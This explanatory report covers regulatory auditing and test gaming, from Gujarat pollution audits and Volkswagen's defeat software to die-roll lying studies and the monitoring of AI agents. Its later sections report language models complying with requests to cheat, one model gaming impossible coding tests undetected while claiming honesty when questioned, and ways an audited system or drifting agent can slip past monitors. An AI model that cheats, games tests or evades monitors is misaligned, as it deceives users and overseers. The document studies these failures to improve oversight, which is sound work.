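### Cleaner plants, but not more compliant ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

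The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made nearly all the improvement, perhaps because the regulator was most likely to penalize them. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over a limit, but in over 70% when the plant was more than ten times over.

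The new audits made small violations easier to detect, but the regulator still punished mainly large ones, so a plant at 1.3 times the limit risked little by reporting accurately. As the single-reading test showed, a penalty that deters large deviations can still be too weak to deter small ones.

### Which part of the reform worked

The plants in the new system got every change at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and some may be useless alone. A central fund, for example, would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

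Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonuses began. But this comparison was not randomised, so it depends on an assumption about how the reports would have changed without the bonuses, and the researchers also reassigned auditors to plants that year.

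The repeat checks probably mattered too. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately on a client if the engineers had recently checked another of their clients, presumably because they realised this one could be checked too. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor whom nobody checked could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

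In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer passes at the plants where the new rules applied. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the result.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), by the same team, tests whether more frequent inspections help. The team doubled the inspection rate for a group of Indian plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the team estimates that the regulator's chosen inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

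A random visit is less likely than a targeted one to find an extreme polluter, and the regulator rarely penalizes other plants heavily. In an earlier version of their paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as a normal one. Targeting uses a small number of inspectors well, but a plant that stays moderately over the limit can expect few visits and a mild response. More random inspections would deter such a plant only if the regulator also punished moderate violations.

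### Cars that ran cleaner in the laboratory

In Europe, laboratories measured car emissions properly, but the cars behaved differently on the road. The Euro 6 standard limits a new diesel car to 80 milligrams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and help to form smog. In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017), the European Commission reported that emissions were substantially higher on the road than in the laboratory test, particularly for NOx from diesel cars. The laboratory test followed a fixed routine, so manufacturers knew in advance which speeds and temperatures to prepare for.

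Volkswagen went further and programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test. The software turned the emission controls fully on in the laboratory and weakened them in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars on the road and found NOx emissions many times the American limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

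The EU introduced road tests in 2016, having already been working on them. A portable instrument measures the exhaust while someone drives the car in ordinary traffic. This makes it much harder for software to distinguish a test from a normal journey.

### A tolerance band written into law

Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), the European Commission said that road limits should take the uncertainty of the measurements into account. It did this by multiplying the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor". A car passes the road test if its measured emissions are no higher than the result:

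| Stage | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary factor | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Final factor, as first adopted | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| Final factor, after revision | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the rules, explains that the final factor was 1 plus a margin for the instruments' uncertainty. That margin was therefore 0.5, or 40 mg/km, when the Commission first adopted the factors. The temporary factor allowed another 48 mg/km. According to BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling*, the Commission was giving manufacturers time to adapt, which they had lobbied for.

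Camera error likewise explains only part of the tolerance band in British speeding thresholds. But a driver doing 34 mph in a 30 mph zone is still breaking the law, whereas a car that emitted 160 mg/km in the road test had legally passed. There was a case for a transition, since manufacturers had designed their existing models for the laboratory test. Whether to allow one was a decision about costs and public health that regulators would have faced even with better instruments.

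The part of the margin that covers measurement error should shrink as the instruments improve. A review by the Commission's research centre, based on more than 550 tests, found the margin could fall from 0.43 to 0.23, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*.

Suppose that with a margin of 0.23, a car emitting exactly the limit of 80 mg/km has a 5% chance of failing. The standard deviation of the measurement is then about 11 mg/km. A car whose true emissions are 100 mg/km fails 56% of the time with the smaller margin and only 10% of the time with the larger one. Keeping the larger margin would reduce the false alarm probability from 5% to 0.1%, but a manufacturer that knew its cars' true emissions could exceed the limit by a quarter with little risk.

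### The cities' challenge

Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the EU's courts to annul the road limits, arguing that the Commission had no right to make them weaker than Euro 6. They won the first round in December 2018. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities* (2018), the 80 mg/km limit was an essential part of a law that the Commission could implement but not amend, and that law required cars to meet the limit in real driving. The court also found that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, one this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard.

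Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the higher court set the ruling aside, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains. It held that the cities could not bring the case because the regulation did not directly affect their legal powers, and it did not decide whether the conformity factors were lawful. The cities had feared that they could not keep cars that passed the road test off their streets, but the court held that the law in question governed the sale and registration of cars, not their later use, so the cities could still restrict traffic to reduce pollution. The General Court had left the road limits in force during any appeal, so its annulment never took effect.

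The Commission later tightened the rule anyway. The ICCT, a research group that studies transport emissions, lists a NOx factor of 1.10 under the Euro 6e standard (ICCT 2022). The standard applied to new models from September 2023 and to all new vehicles from September 2024, according to the UK government's *EM on an EU regulation to introduce Euro 6e emissions requirements* (2023). The next standard, Euro 7, applies to newly approved car models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later, under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024. In December 2026, models approved earlier can therefore still be sold under Euro 6e, with its factor of 1.10.

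### Setting a pass mark when manufacturers can fake the result

Although measurement error is a reason to make the pass mark looser than the true limit, regulators also have a reason to make it stricter, because manufacturers can fake results. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out how much stricter it should be. In their model, a regulator wants to approve only cars that meet the limit. The manufacturer wants every car approved and can secretly make a car look cleaner than it is, at a cost that rises with the size of the falsification. The regulator announces in advance the chance of approval for each test result.

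Suppose the limit is 80 mg/km, cars' true emissions are spread evenly between 50 and 100, and approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer. Suppose also that faking a lower reading costs 1/20 per mg/km. If the pass mark is 80, the manufacturer can get a car that emits 90 to pass for 0.5, so it gains by cheating. The same is true for every car between 80 and 100.

Now suppose the regulator moves the pass mark to 60 mg/km. For a car at 80, the manufacturer would have to fake a reduction of 20 mg/km, which costs as much as approval is worth. Faking would cost more than that for a dirtier car, so no car above the limit passes. A car at 70 meets the limit but not the pass mark, so its manufacturer fakes a reduction of 10 mg/km at a cost of 0.5 and gets approval. The regulator makes the right decision about every car, but only because the manufacturers of some compliant cars cheat.

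In the paper's notation, s is how far a car beats the limit, and γc(t|s) is the cost of making it look as if it beats the limit by t. The best pass mark, ŝ, is the point where

γc(ŝ|0) = 1,

so that a car exactly at the limit has nothing to gain by faking.

If faking costs only 1/40 per mg/km and approval is worth 1, no pass mark is strict enough to stop cars over the limit from faking. Even if the pass mark is 50, the cleanest possible result, faking it costs a car at the limit only 0.75, and every car below 90 would gain by faking. The regulator can prevent this by giving cars slightly over the limit some chance of approval if they test honestly. For example, faking a result of 50 costs a car at 84 0.85 and guarantees approval, for a gain of 0.15. If an honest result of 84 brings a 15% chance of approval, the car has nothing to gain by faking.

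This still requires compliant cars to fake. Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021), in an earlier version of the paper, also designed tests that give nobody a reason to fake. For the same example, the three approaches give these chances of approval:

| True emissions | Simple pass mark of 80 | Best test for the regulator | Best test without faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg/km | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 70 mg/km | 100% | 100%, after faking | 75% |
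| 84 mg/km | 100%, after faking | 15% | 40% |
| 90 mg/km | 100%, after faking | 0% | 25% |
| 100 mg/km | 100%, after faking | 0% | 0% |

The test without faking wrongly approves and wrongly rejects more cars, but the manufacturer of a 70 mg/km car doesn't have to spend half the value of approval on making the car look cleaner. If faking is even cheaper and the average car is too dirty to approve, the regulator's best test also rejects some compliant cars at random. If faking costs nothing, the test provides no information.

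These results rest on strong assumptions. The regulator must know what faking costs and commit to the announced chances of approval. A commitment to approve 15% of cars that tested at 84 would be hard to defend in public. Faking a result in two stages must cost at least as much as faking it all at once. For a car at the limit, making it look as clean as possible must either cost at least as much as making it look as dirty as possible or cost more than approval is worth.

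The model also leaves out measurement error, so it cannot show how to balance a stricter pass mark against a margin for inaccurate instruments. It treats each car's true emissions as fixed, though in practice a manufacturer might respond to a stricter pass mark by building a cleaner car, which would be another argument for strictness.

Once a manufacturer has installed test-cheating software like Volkswagen's, faking a large reduction in emissions may be little harder than faking a small one, in which case a stricter laboratory limit would deter little cheating. Road tests should work better because they are harder to fake. In the model, the regulator does better as faking becomes harder, until it can approve every compliant car and reject all the others.

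The reform in Gujarat worked in a similar way. Plants and auditors had told the researchers that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees. Repeat checks and pay for accuracy gave auditors more to lose from a false pass, which would have raised the bribe a plant had to offer for one.

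## Reported die rolls: partial lying by people and by AI systems acting for them

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) used private die rolls to study how far people depart from the truth when nobody can catch them. Nobody else can check a private roll afterwards, whereas engineers in Gujarat could expose a false pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again. They ran the experiment with students in Zurich between 2004 and 2007.

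Each student rolled a die and typed the number into a computer. Typing 1 to 5 earned the student that many Swiss francs, each worth about 80 cents, and typing 6 earned nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions told students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so nobody could tell what the first roll was from the number left showing on the desk. The experimenters stayed out of the room.

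A student who cared only about money would claim 5 francs whatever the die showed, since no claim could bring a penalty. Most students did not:

| Payment claimed | Expected if everyone is honest | First time (389 students) | Second time (111 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 francs | 16.7% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 franc | 16.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| 2 francs | 16.7% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| 3 francs | 16.7% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
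| 4 francs | 16.7% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| 5 francs | 16.7% | 35.0% | 52.3% |

The 6.4% of students who claimed zero were presumably telling the truth, since hardly anyone has a reason to claim zero falsely. Honest students should roll the unpaid number a sixth of the time, so they make up about six times 6.4%, or 39%, of all students. About 16.7% of students should have rolled the number that pays 5 francs, but 35% claimed it, so about 18.3% claimed it falsely. Students who would always claim 5 francs will really have rolled it a sixth of the time, so their share is at most 18.3% × 6/5, or 22%.

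Other students lied but claimed less than the maximum, which Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi call partial lying. Only about 16.7% of students can have rolled the number that paid 4 francs, but 27.2% reported it, so at least one student in ten lied to get 4 francs when they could have claimed 5.

Some partial liars may have used their second roll. A student who rolled twice and reported the better result would claim 4 francs 25% of the time and 5 francs 31% of the time, close to the actual figures. But such a student would also claim 3 francs 19% of the time, more than the actual 13%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

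### How many reports it takes

Dishonesty in the Zurich group was easy to detect because 62% claimed 4 or 5 francs, when only a third would be expected to if everyone reported honestly. That excess is about 12 standard deviations. Detecting a smaller amount of lying takes many more reports.

Suppose that a tenth of the people who roll a low number claim 4 or 5 francs anyway. The share of high claims then rises from 1/3 to 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/10), or 40%. With 100 reports and a 5% false alarm probability, the alarm threshold is about 41%, so the group will usually pass. To detect the lying 90% of the time, the experimenter needs about

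n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p(1 − p))) / (p − p₀)]²

reports, where p₀ is the honest share of high claims (1/3) and p is the actual share.

| Share of low rollers who make a high claim | High claims in the group | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 28 |
| 20% | 47% | 113 |
| 10% | 40% | 443 |
| 5% | 37% | 1,750 |

Halving the amount of lying roughly quadruples the number of reports needed to detect it. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) shows the same pattern in simulated honest rolls, which differed from a perfectly even distribution by about 18% on average with 100 rolls and about 9% with 389.

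As with bunching in company profits, the experimenter cannot prove that any one person lied, however many take part. In Zurich, 35.0% of students claimed 5 francs, but only about 16.7% should have rolled it, so accusing everyone who made that claim would be wrong about half the time. Accusing everyone who claimed 4 francs could be wrong up to 61% of the time.

*Automated Deception Detection from Videos* also describes a version in which participants knew a camera was recording their rolls. Most people who rolled one of the two worst numbers claimed one of the two best. Of all participants, 58% reported truthfully. The paper compares this with the 39% in Zurich, but the 39% is an estimate of how many students would have been honest whatever they rolled, while the 58% includes people who rolled a good number and had no reason to lie. Counted the same way as the 58%, up to about 71% of the Zurich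 reports could have been true.

### Why people stop short of the biggest lie

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. They put every result on a scale where 0 means that a group earned as much as honest people would and 1 means that everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the largest possible payment is $1, the average payment is 50 cents when everyone is honest, $1 when everyone claims the maximum, and 62 cents for real participants. The Zurich students were more dishonest than most, at about 0.41.

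Partial lying was also widespread. In nearly all the experiments with six possible results, participants claimed the second-highest payment more than a sixth of the time.

Larger rewards made little difference, even though participants' maximum gain ranged from a few cents to $50. *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), which covered 565 experiments, found that reward size does matter. It also included other tasks, such as games in which one player can mislead another, so the two results may be compatible.

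One explanation for partial lying is that bigger lies feel worse. Another is that people want to look honest, and a claim of 4 francs looks less suspicious than a claim of 5. If only the size of the lie matters, letting the experimenter see the true number should not change what people report. If appearances matter, a partial lie should lose its advantage, because the experimenter will recognise it as a lie.

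*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) found that more people lied partially when the experimenter could not see the true number. Abeler and colleagues found less lying overall when the experimenter could see it. They also ran an experiment in which participants drew from an urn with two possible results. When the chance of drawing the better result rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely reported it rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because the claim was easier to believe.

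Abeler and colleagues conclude that people care about both being honest and being seen as honest. No model with only one of these motives fitted all their evidence.

One of the Zurich results fits this explanation less well. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi gave some students five coins in an envelope, told them to take what they had earned, and had them seal the rest in an envelope and drop it in a box. Nobody could tell who had taken what, so if partial liars were trying to impress the experimenter, many should have switched to 5 francs. Yet 24% still took 4 francs, compared with 29% of students whose envelopes the experimenter could trace, and the difference could easily be chance. Partial liars may have wanted to think well of themselves instead.

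Modesty may also play a part. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 students choose any payment up to 5 francs without rolling a die, and five of them took less than the maximum even though taking it required no lie.

Wanting to look honest helps a monitor because it restrains even people who can't be punished. But it also pushes liars towards numbers that look plausible, so a monitor who checks only for claims of the maximum will underestimate the lying.

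### Whether standards slip over time

Of the Zurich students, 111 took part more than once, usually because they had signed up for another experiment and found this one added at the end. The share who claimed 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. Estimated by the same method as before, the share of honest students was only 27% the second time, and the share who would always claim the maximum had risen to 42%.

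Across their studies, Abeler and colleagues found that people who reported repeatedly claimed less, the opposite of the gradual loss of standards that the Zurich students seem to show. The difference may come from how the repetition worked. The Zurich students returned after finding that nothing had happened to them the first time, whereas someone who reports 20 rolls in a row can't keep claiming the best number without looking like a liar.

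A monitor's standards might slip too. In experiments published in 2009 by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, people decided whether to approve others' estimates of the money in a jar. They reportedly accepted inflated estimates more readily when the inflation grew slowly than when it came in one jump. Harvard University later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the misconduct, but the finding is a good reason to treat the 2009 result as a hypothesis.

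Gino also co-wrote one of the 90 studies that Abeler and colleagues combined. It contributed 304 of the 44,390 participants, or less than 1%, so leaving it out would barely change the average.

Even a checker with no psychological weakness can let inflation through by comparing each figure only with the one before. If the checker accepts any estimate up to 5% higher than the last, a $10 estimate can grow to $16.29 in ten rounds. A checker who applied the same 5% limit to the original $10 would object in the second round.

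### Handing the report to a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what happens when people leave the reporting to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a simple computer program to do it, in one of three ways:

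- With rules, they specified what the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes.
- With a goal, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The researchers counted participants as honest only if they asked for accurate reports throughout. They classed always reporting six, or choosing the setting for maximum profit, as full cheating and anything in between as partial cheating.

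| Who reported, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participants themselves | 95% |
| Program, following rules | about 75% |
| Program, learning from training data | about 50% |
| Program, pursuing a goal | about 15% |

The 597 participants in this experiment had to use the method they were given. In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the program groups could report for themselves instead, and about half did. Those who chose to use the program were about as honest as those required to use it in the first experiment.

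The 95% honesty rate is far higher than the share of honest students in Zurich. The stakes were tiny, and the rolls appeared on a screen, which tends to make people more honest. But both conditions were the same for every group, so they don't explain why honesty fell when people used the program.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program instead of spelling out the lie, as they would have to when writing a rule to report a 1 as a 6.

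Part of the difference may come from how many dishonest choices each method offered. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so setting the dial at random would give an honest choice 14% of the time, close to the actual rate. Choosing training data at random would give an honest choice a third of the time. But people clearly weren't choosing at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of participants who used the dial cheated fully, while chance would produce 14%. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

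Many of the other dial users chose a position in the middle. The program then picked a target total between the true one and the maximum of 60 and changed individual reported rolls until they added up to it. Participants could therefore inflate the total without choosing any false numbers themselves.

This kind of shading would be hard to detect without a record of the true rolls. Ten honest rolls add up to 35 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. A total of 42 is a fifth higher than that average, but ten honest rolls total 42 or more about 11% of the time. They would all be sixes only about once in 60 million attempts.

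### Following dishonest instructions

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for another person and for a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). In the die-roll task, people did not clearly ask for more cheating from the model than from a person. The writers themselves rated about a quarter of the instructions as dishonest.

Writers described about 10% of their instructions as requests for partial cheating, but independent readers classified 25% that way. A monitor who reads the instructions may therefore disagree with their writer about whether they ask for dishonesty.

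Another 975 people acted as agents and earned a bonus for doing what the writer of their instructions intended. According to the Max Planck Institute, 42% of human agents complied when the instructions asked for full cheating, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4. In further tests, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Full cheating meant declaring nothing. The working paper by Köbis and colleagues shows how agents responded when the instructions asked for this:

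| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

People were no more likely than GPT-4 to declare the full income, but many declared part of it, while GPT-4 nearly always declared everything or nothing. This makes GPT-4 more harmful in this game, because the Red Cross loses more money. It may also make GPT-4 easier to catch, since a tax office can spot a declaration of zero more easily than one that is 20% too low. But how easy it is to catch depends on its instructions. When asked to cheat partially, GPT-4 declared only part of the income 30% of the time, compared with 41% for people.

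### What reduced the cheating

To discourage the language models from cheating, the researchers added one of three messages. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The second said more specifically that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting. The researchers put each message either in the system prompt, where a company gives a model its standing instructions, or at the end of the user's own message.

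The prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best. With the other five combinations, GPT-4 was honest most of the time, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still mostly cheated. In the tax game, adding the specific message to the system prompt had no clear effect, but most messages placed after the user's instructions worked, although less well with Llama.

Köbis and colleagues do not find this encouraging. A company can easily put a general warning in every system prompt, but it would have to write a separate prohibition for each task and insert it after the user's text. It would also have to anticipate each task, because a ban on misreporting die rolls would not cover expense claims.

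They also suggest changing what people can ask for. An interface could avoid offering vague goals such as "maximize profit" and make it easy for people to do the job themselves. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

A person who wants a dishonest report can also choose an agent who is likely to provide one. In a separate study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how different agents had reported die rolls and let them choose one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Factories in Gujarat had a similar opportunity when they could choose their own pollution auditors.

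The language models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested newer ones on a different kind of cheating. It gave five models programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, because one test of the finished program contradicted the instructions. A model could report the problem, or cheat by changing the test or writing a program that passed it.

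Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 19 of those 103. It never changed the test, so a monitor that looked only for altered tests would have missed every case of cheating.

These results show that models released around the same time can behave very differently, though they do not show whether the newer models would misreport die rolls on request. They also suggest that questioning a model is a poor way to find out what it will do. When the researchers described 200 situations in which a model could take a dishonest shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the honest option every time, as did both Claude models.

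## AI systems under repeated audit: what a tolerance band lets through

The die-roll experiments ended after a few reports, but many AI systems run for months. An AI agent uses a language model and software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It may trade, answer customers or edit files thousands of times without a person watching each action. Its behaviour varies even when nothing is wrong, because some requests are harder than others and computers are sometimes busy. Whoever monitors the agent has to decide how much variation to accept, and its behaviour can change a good deal within that tolerance band.

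### A band around an agent's response time

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. Alice owns an agent that trades on a financial platform, and she has registered the model it runs on. The platform wants to know whether someone has secretly replaced that model. It cannot inspect the model because Alice keeps the details private, so it monitors the agent's behavior.

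The agent's response time has averaged 200 milliseconds (ms), with a standard deviation of 15 ms. The platform accepts anything within three standard deviations, or 45 ms, of that average. A reading of 280 ms, which is 80 ms above the average, sets off the alarm, but a reading of 230 ms, which is 30 ms above it, does not.

If the errors are normal, an unchanged agent sets off the alarm on only 0.27% of readings. An agent whose true average has slowed by 30 ms sets it off 16% of the time, and one that has slowed by 80 ms, 99%. Averaging nine independent readings would narrow the band from 45 ms to 15 ms and catch the 30 ms slowdown almost every time. But if a slow network delayed all nine, the platform would suspect a new model even though the agent had not changed.

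Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect a replacement only if it moves some measured behaviour outside its band. They suggest measuring more behaviours, such as how often the agent refuses a request, and replacing arbitrary limits with statistical ones, including the cumulative sum test used in plutonium accounting. Measuring more behaviours also causes more false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each with a three-sigma band, an unchanged agent would set off at least one alarm 5.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a single measure.

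### Why tuning pushes a system towards the limit

Suppose Alice wants to run her agent more cheaply. She uses an automated process that tries thousands of small changes, such as renting fewer computers, and keeps any that cut costs without setting off the alarm. Most of the changes that save money make the agent a few milliseconds slower. The process will keep accepting them until the response time is close to 245 ms, where further slowdowns begin to set off the alarm.

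The agent ends up near the limit because slowing down saves money and brings no penalty until the alarm sounds, even though nobody has tried to deceive the platform. Any system that someone optimises against a fixed threshold will tend to do the same if going further into the band brings some benefit. If faster responses earned Alice more than they cost, the process would move the agent away from the limit.

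Measurement noise can take the agent past the limit because some versions that should fail will pass by luck. A version that is really 50 ms slower should fail, but when the noise has a standard deviation of 15 ms, it passes 37% of single tests. If the process tests each version up to five times and accepts a single pass, this one has a 90% chance of being accepted.

This makes clustering near a limit weak evidence of intent. In Gujarat, independent measurements showed that the auditors' readings were false, whereas here the readings can cluster even when they are accurate. The platform could reduce the clustering by applying a small penalty for every millisecond of delay, even within the band. It could also judge the agent partly on measures that are not used in tuning.

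### Twelve reports in six years

The platform in that example measures response times itself. Regulators often depend on figures that companies report about their own systems. The European Union requires large online platforms to report every six months on how they moderate content, and its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep monitoring them after release.

To study this kind of oversight, Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that files 12 six-monthly reports. Each report gives a rate, which could be the share of decisions that the company's system got right, and the number of cases behind it. The true rate starts at 50% in most of the simulations and drifts by about two percentage points between reports. The auditor checks some of the reports and flags one if

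|r − t| > 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n),

where r is the reported rate, t is the true rate and n is the number of cases.

For a reported rate of 50%, the tolerance is about 0.098 with 100 cases and 0.031 with 1,000. A company that overstates its rate by 0.05 will therefore pass with 100 cases but fail with 1,000. The auditor needs about 385 cases to detect a bias of that size. Because the company chooses how many cases to report on, it controls the width of its tolerance band.

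The simulated companies follow several strategies. One always adds 0.05 to its rate. Another does so while cutting its sample from 1,000 cases to 100 whenever the true rate is below 40%. A third knows the audit dates, reports honestly on those dates and adds 0.05 the rest of the time. The table shows how many reports go by before the auditor catches each of them:

| Company's strategy | Audit every third report | Same dates, with a minimum sample | Escalation after suspicion |
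|---|---|---|---|
| Always overstates by 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Overstates by 0.05 and cuts the sample | Never | 2 | Never |
| Overstates by 0.05 only between audits | Never | Never | Never |

A fourth strategy resembles Alice's tuning process. For each report, the company calculates its rate in five ways and uses the highest. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest will be about 0.047 too high on average, even if the company could defend each one. Audits of every third report catch this after 2.7 reports on average.

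### What each repair fixes

The minimum sample stops companies from widening the band by reporting fewer cases. The auditor flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases, so a company that cuts its sample below that is caught at the first audit. At 500 cases the tolerance is about 0.044, so a bias of 0.05 would still exceed it. But a company with only 300 cases to report fails even if it is honest. A bias of 0.03 also passes, even with 1,000 cases.

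Escalation limits how long a company can keep misreporting after it arouses suspicion. The auditor initially plans only two audits, but checks every later report if it sees a gap above 0.04. If each report covers 1,000 people, a bias of 0.05 misstates each report's results by the equivalent of 50 people. Auditing every third report leaves eight reports unchecked, for a total misstatement equivalent to 400 people, while escalation leaves four unchecked and reduces the total to 200.

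Escalation works less well against the company that cuts its sample. The auditor notices the gap and checks all the remaining reports, but it never flags a report because each gap is still inside the wide tolerance band for 100 cases. None of the simulated auditors pools evidence across audits, which should work better when the same gap appears eight times. Pooling just four audits of 100 cases would narrow the tolerance to about 0.049, enough to expose the bias if the sampling errors were independent.

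A real auditor would also find the 0.04 trigger hard to use with small samples. An honest rate based on 100 cases will be wrong by more than 0.04 about 42% of the time, so the auditor would keep escalating against companies that had done nothing wrong. With 1,000 cases, the error would exceed 0.04 only about 1% of the time.

Neither repair helps against a company that knows the audit dates and behaves well on them. Choosing the dates at random doesn't help if the auditor publishes them in advance. Burnat and Davidson therefore also tested four random dates that the company did not know. The company either overstated its rate every time or guessed four dates and reported honestly only on those. The auditor caught it in all 30 runs of each strategy, after an average of 1.3 reports for the first and 2.1 for the second.

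The guessing strategy had almost no chance of working, because a company guesses all four dates correctly only once in 495 attempts. Secret dates are less effective against occasional cheating. With four secret audits of 12 reports, the chance of escaping depends on how many reports the company falsifies:

| Number of false reports | Chance that no audit falls on one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 42% |
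| 4 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

False alarms also add up over repeated audits. Honest companies with ordinary sampling error failed about 5% of individual audits, which gives each a chance of about 19% of failing at least one of four. Widening the band lowered the overall false alarm rate to at most 6.5%. The auditor then needed 4.2 reports instead of 2.7 to catch the company that picked the highest of five estimates, but it caught a constant bias of 0.05 as quickly as before.

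The simulation shows what each kind of audit can detect, but not how companies would respond to it. Burnat and Davidson scripted every strategy in advance. The companies have no profits or penalties, learn nothing from being caught and do not stop cheating afterwards. The numbers do not come from any real platform's records. The simulated auditor also knows the true rate exactly, whereas a real one would make measurement errors and need a wider band. Secret audit dates might work less well against a company that could learn from past audits.

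### Single actions and accumulated drift

An agent can leave a record of every action, so a monitor does not have to wait for an audit as it would with a company that reports every six months. The simplest approach is to check each action against a list of rules. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) shows how every action can pass such checks while an agent's habits change completely.

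In one simulation, an agent begins by choosing safe tools, such as those that only read data, 75% of the time. By the end it chooses them 15% of the time and mostly uses tools that write data or send messages. The rules permit all of these tools, so 300 separate checks find no violations.

Fernandez also proves that a monitor can't reliably identify drift if it checks each action by itself and reports only whether any broke a rule. Such a monitor gives the same answer for a steady agent and a drifting one, as long as both obey the rules. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The proof doesn't cover rules that use running totals, such as a daily withdrawal limit, where a bank adds each withdrawal to the earlier ones.

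Fernandez's alternative compares the agent with a record of its first 50 steps. The drift score is

0.40T + 0.35R + 0.25L,

where T measures how far the mix of tools has moved from the original, R is the average risk rating of the tools, and L measures any change in how many times work is passed from one agent to another. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 0.20. In the simulation above, that happened 206 steps after the drift began. If the drift was even, safe tools had by then fallen to about 26% of the agent's choices. In a 1,000-step run, apparently with the same change spread more thinly, the alarm took 744 steps.

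The original record stays fixed so that new habits don't become part of the baseline. That happened with another detector Fernandez tested, which compared the agent with its own recent history, and its score peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270. The drawback of a fixed record is that an agent will also appear to have drifted when its owner gives it new duties.

It is hard to judge how well the score would work in practice. Fernandez scripted the drift, did not test a live language model and gives no false alarm rate. In one comparison, a stretch of steps before the drift scored 0.154 and a stretch after it scored 0.217, both close to a threshold of 0.20. Fernandez also accepts that an agent trying to keep its score low might evade detection.

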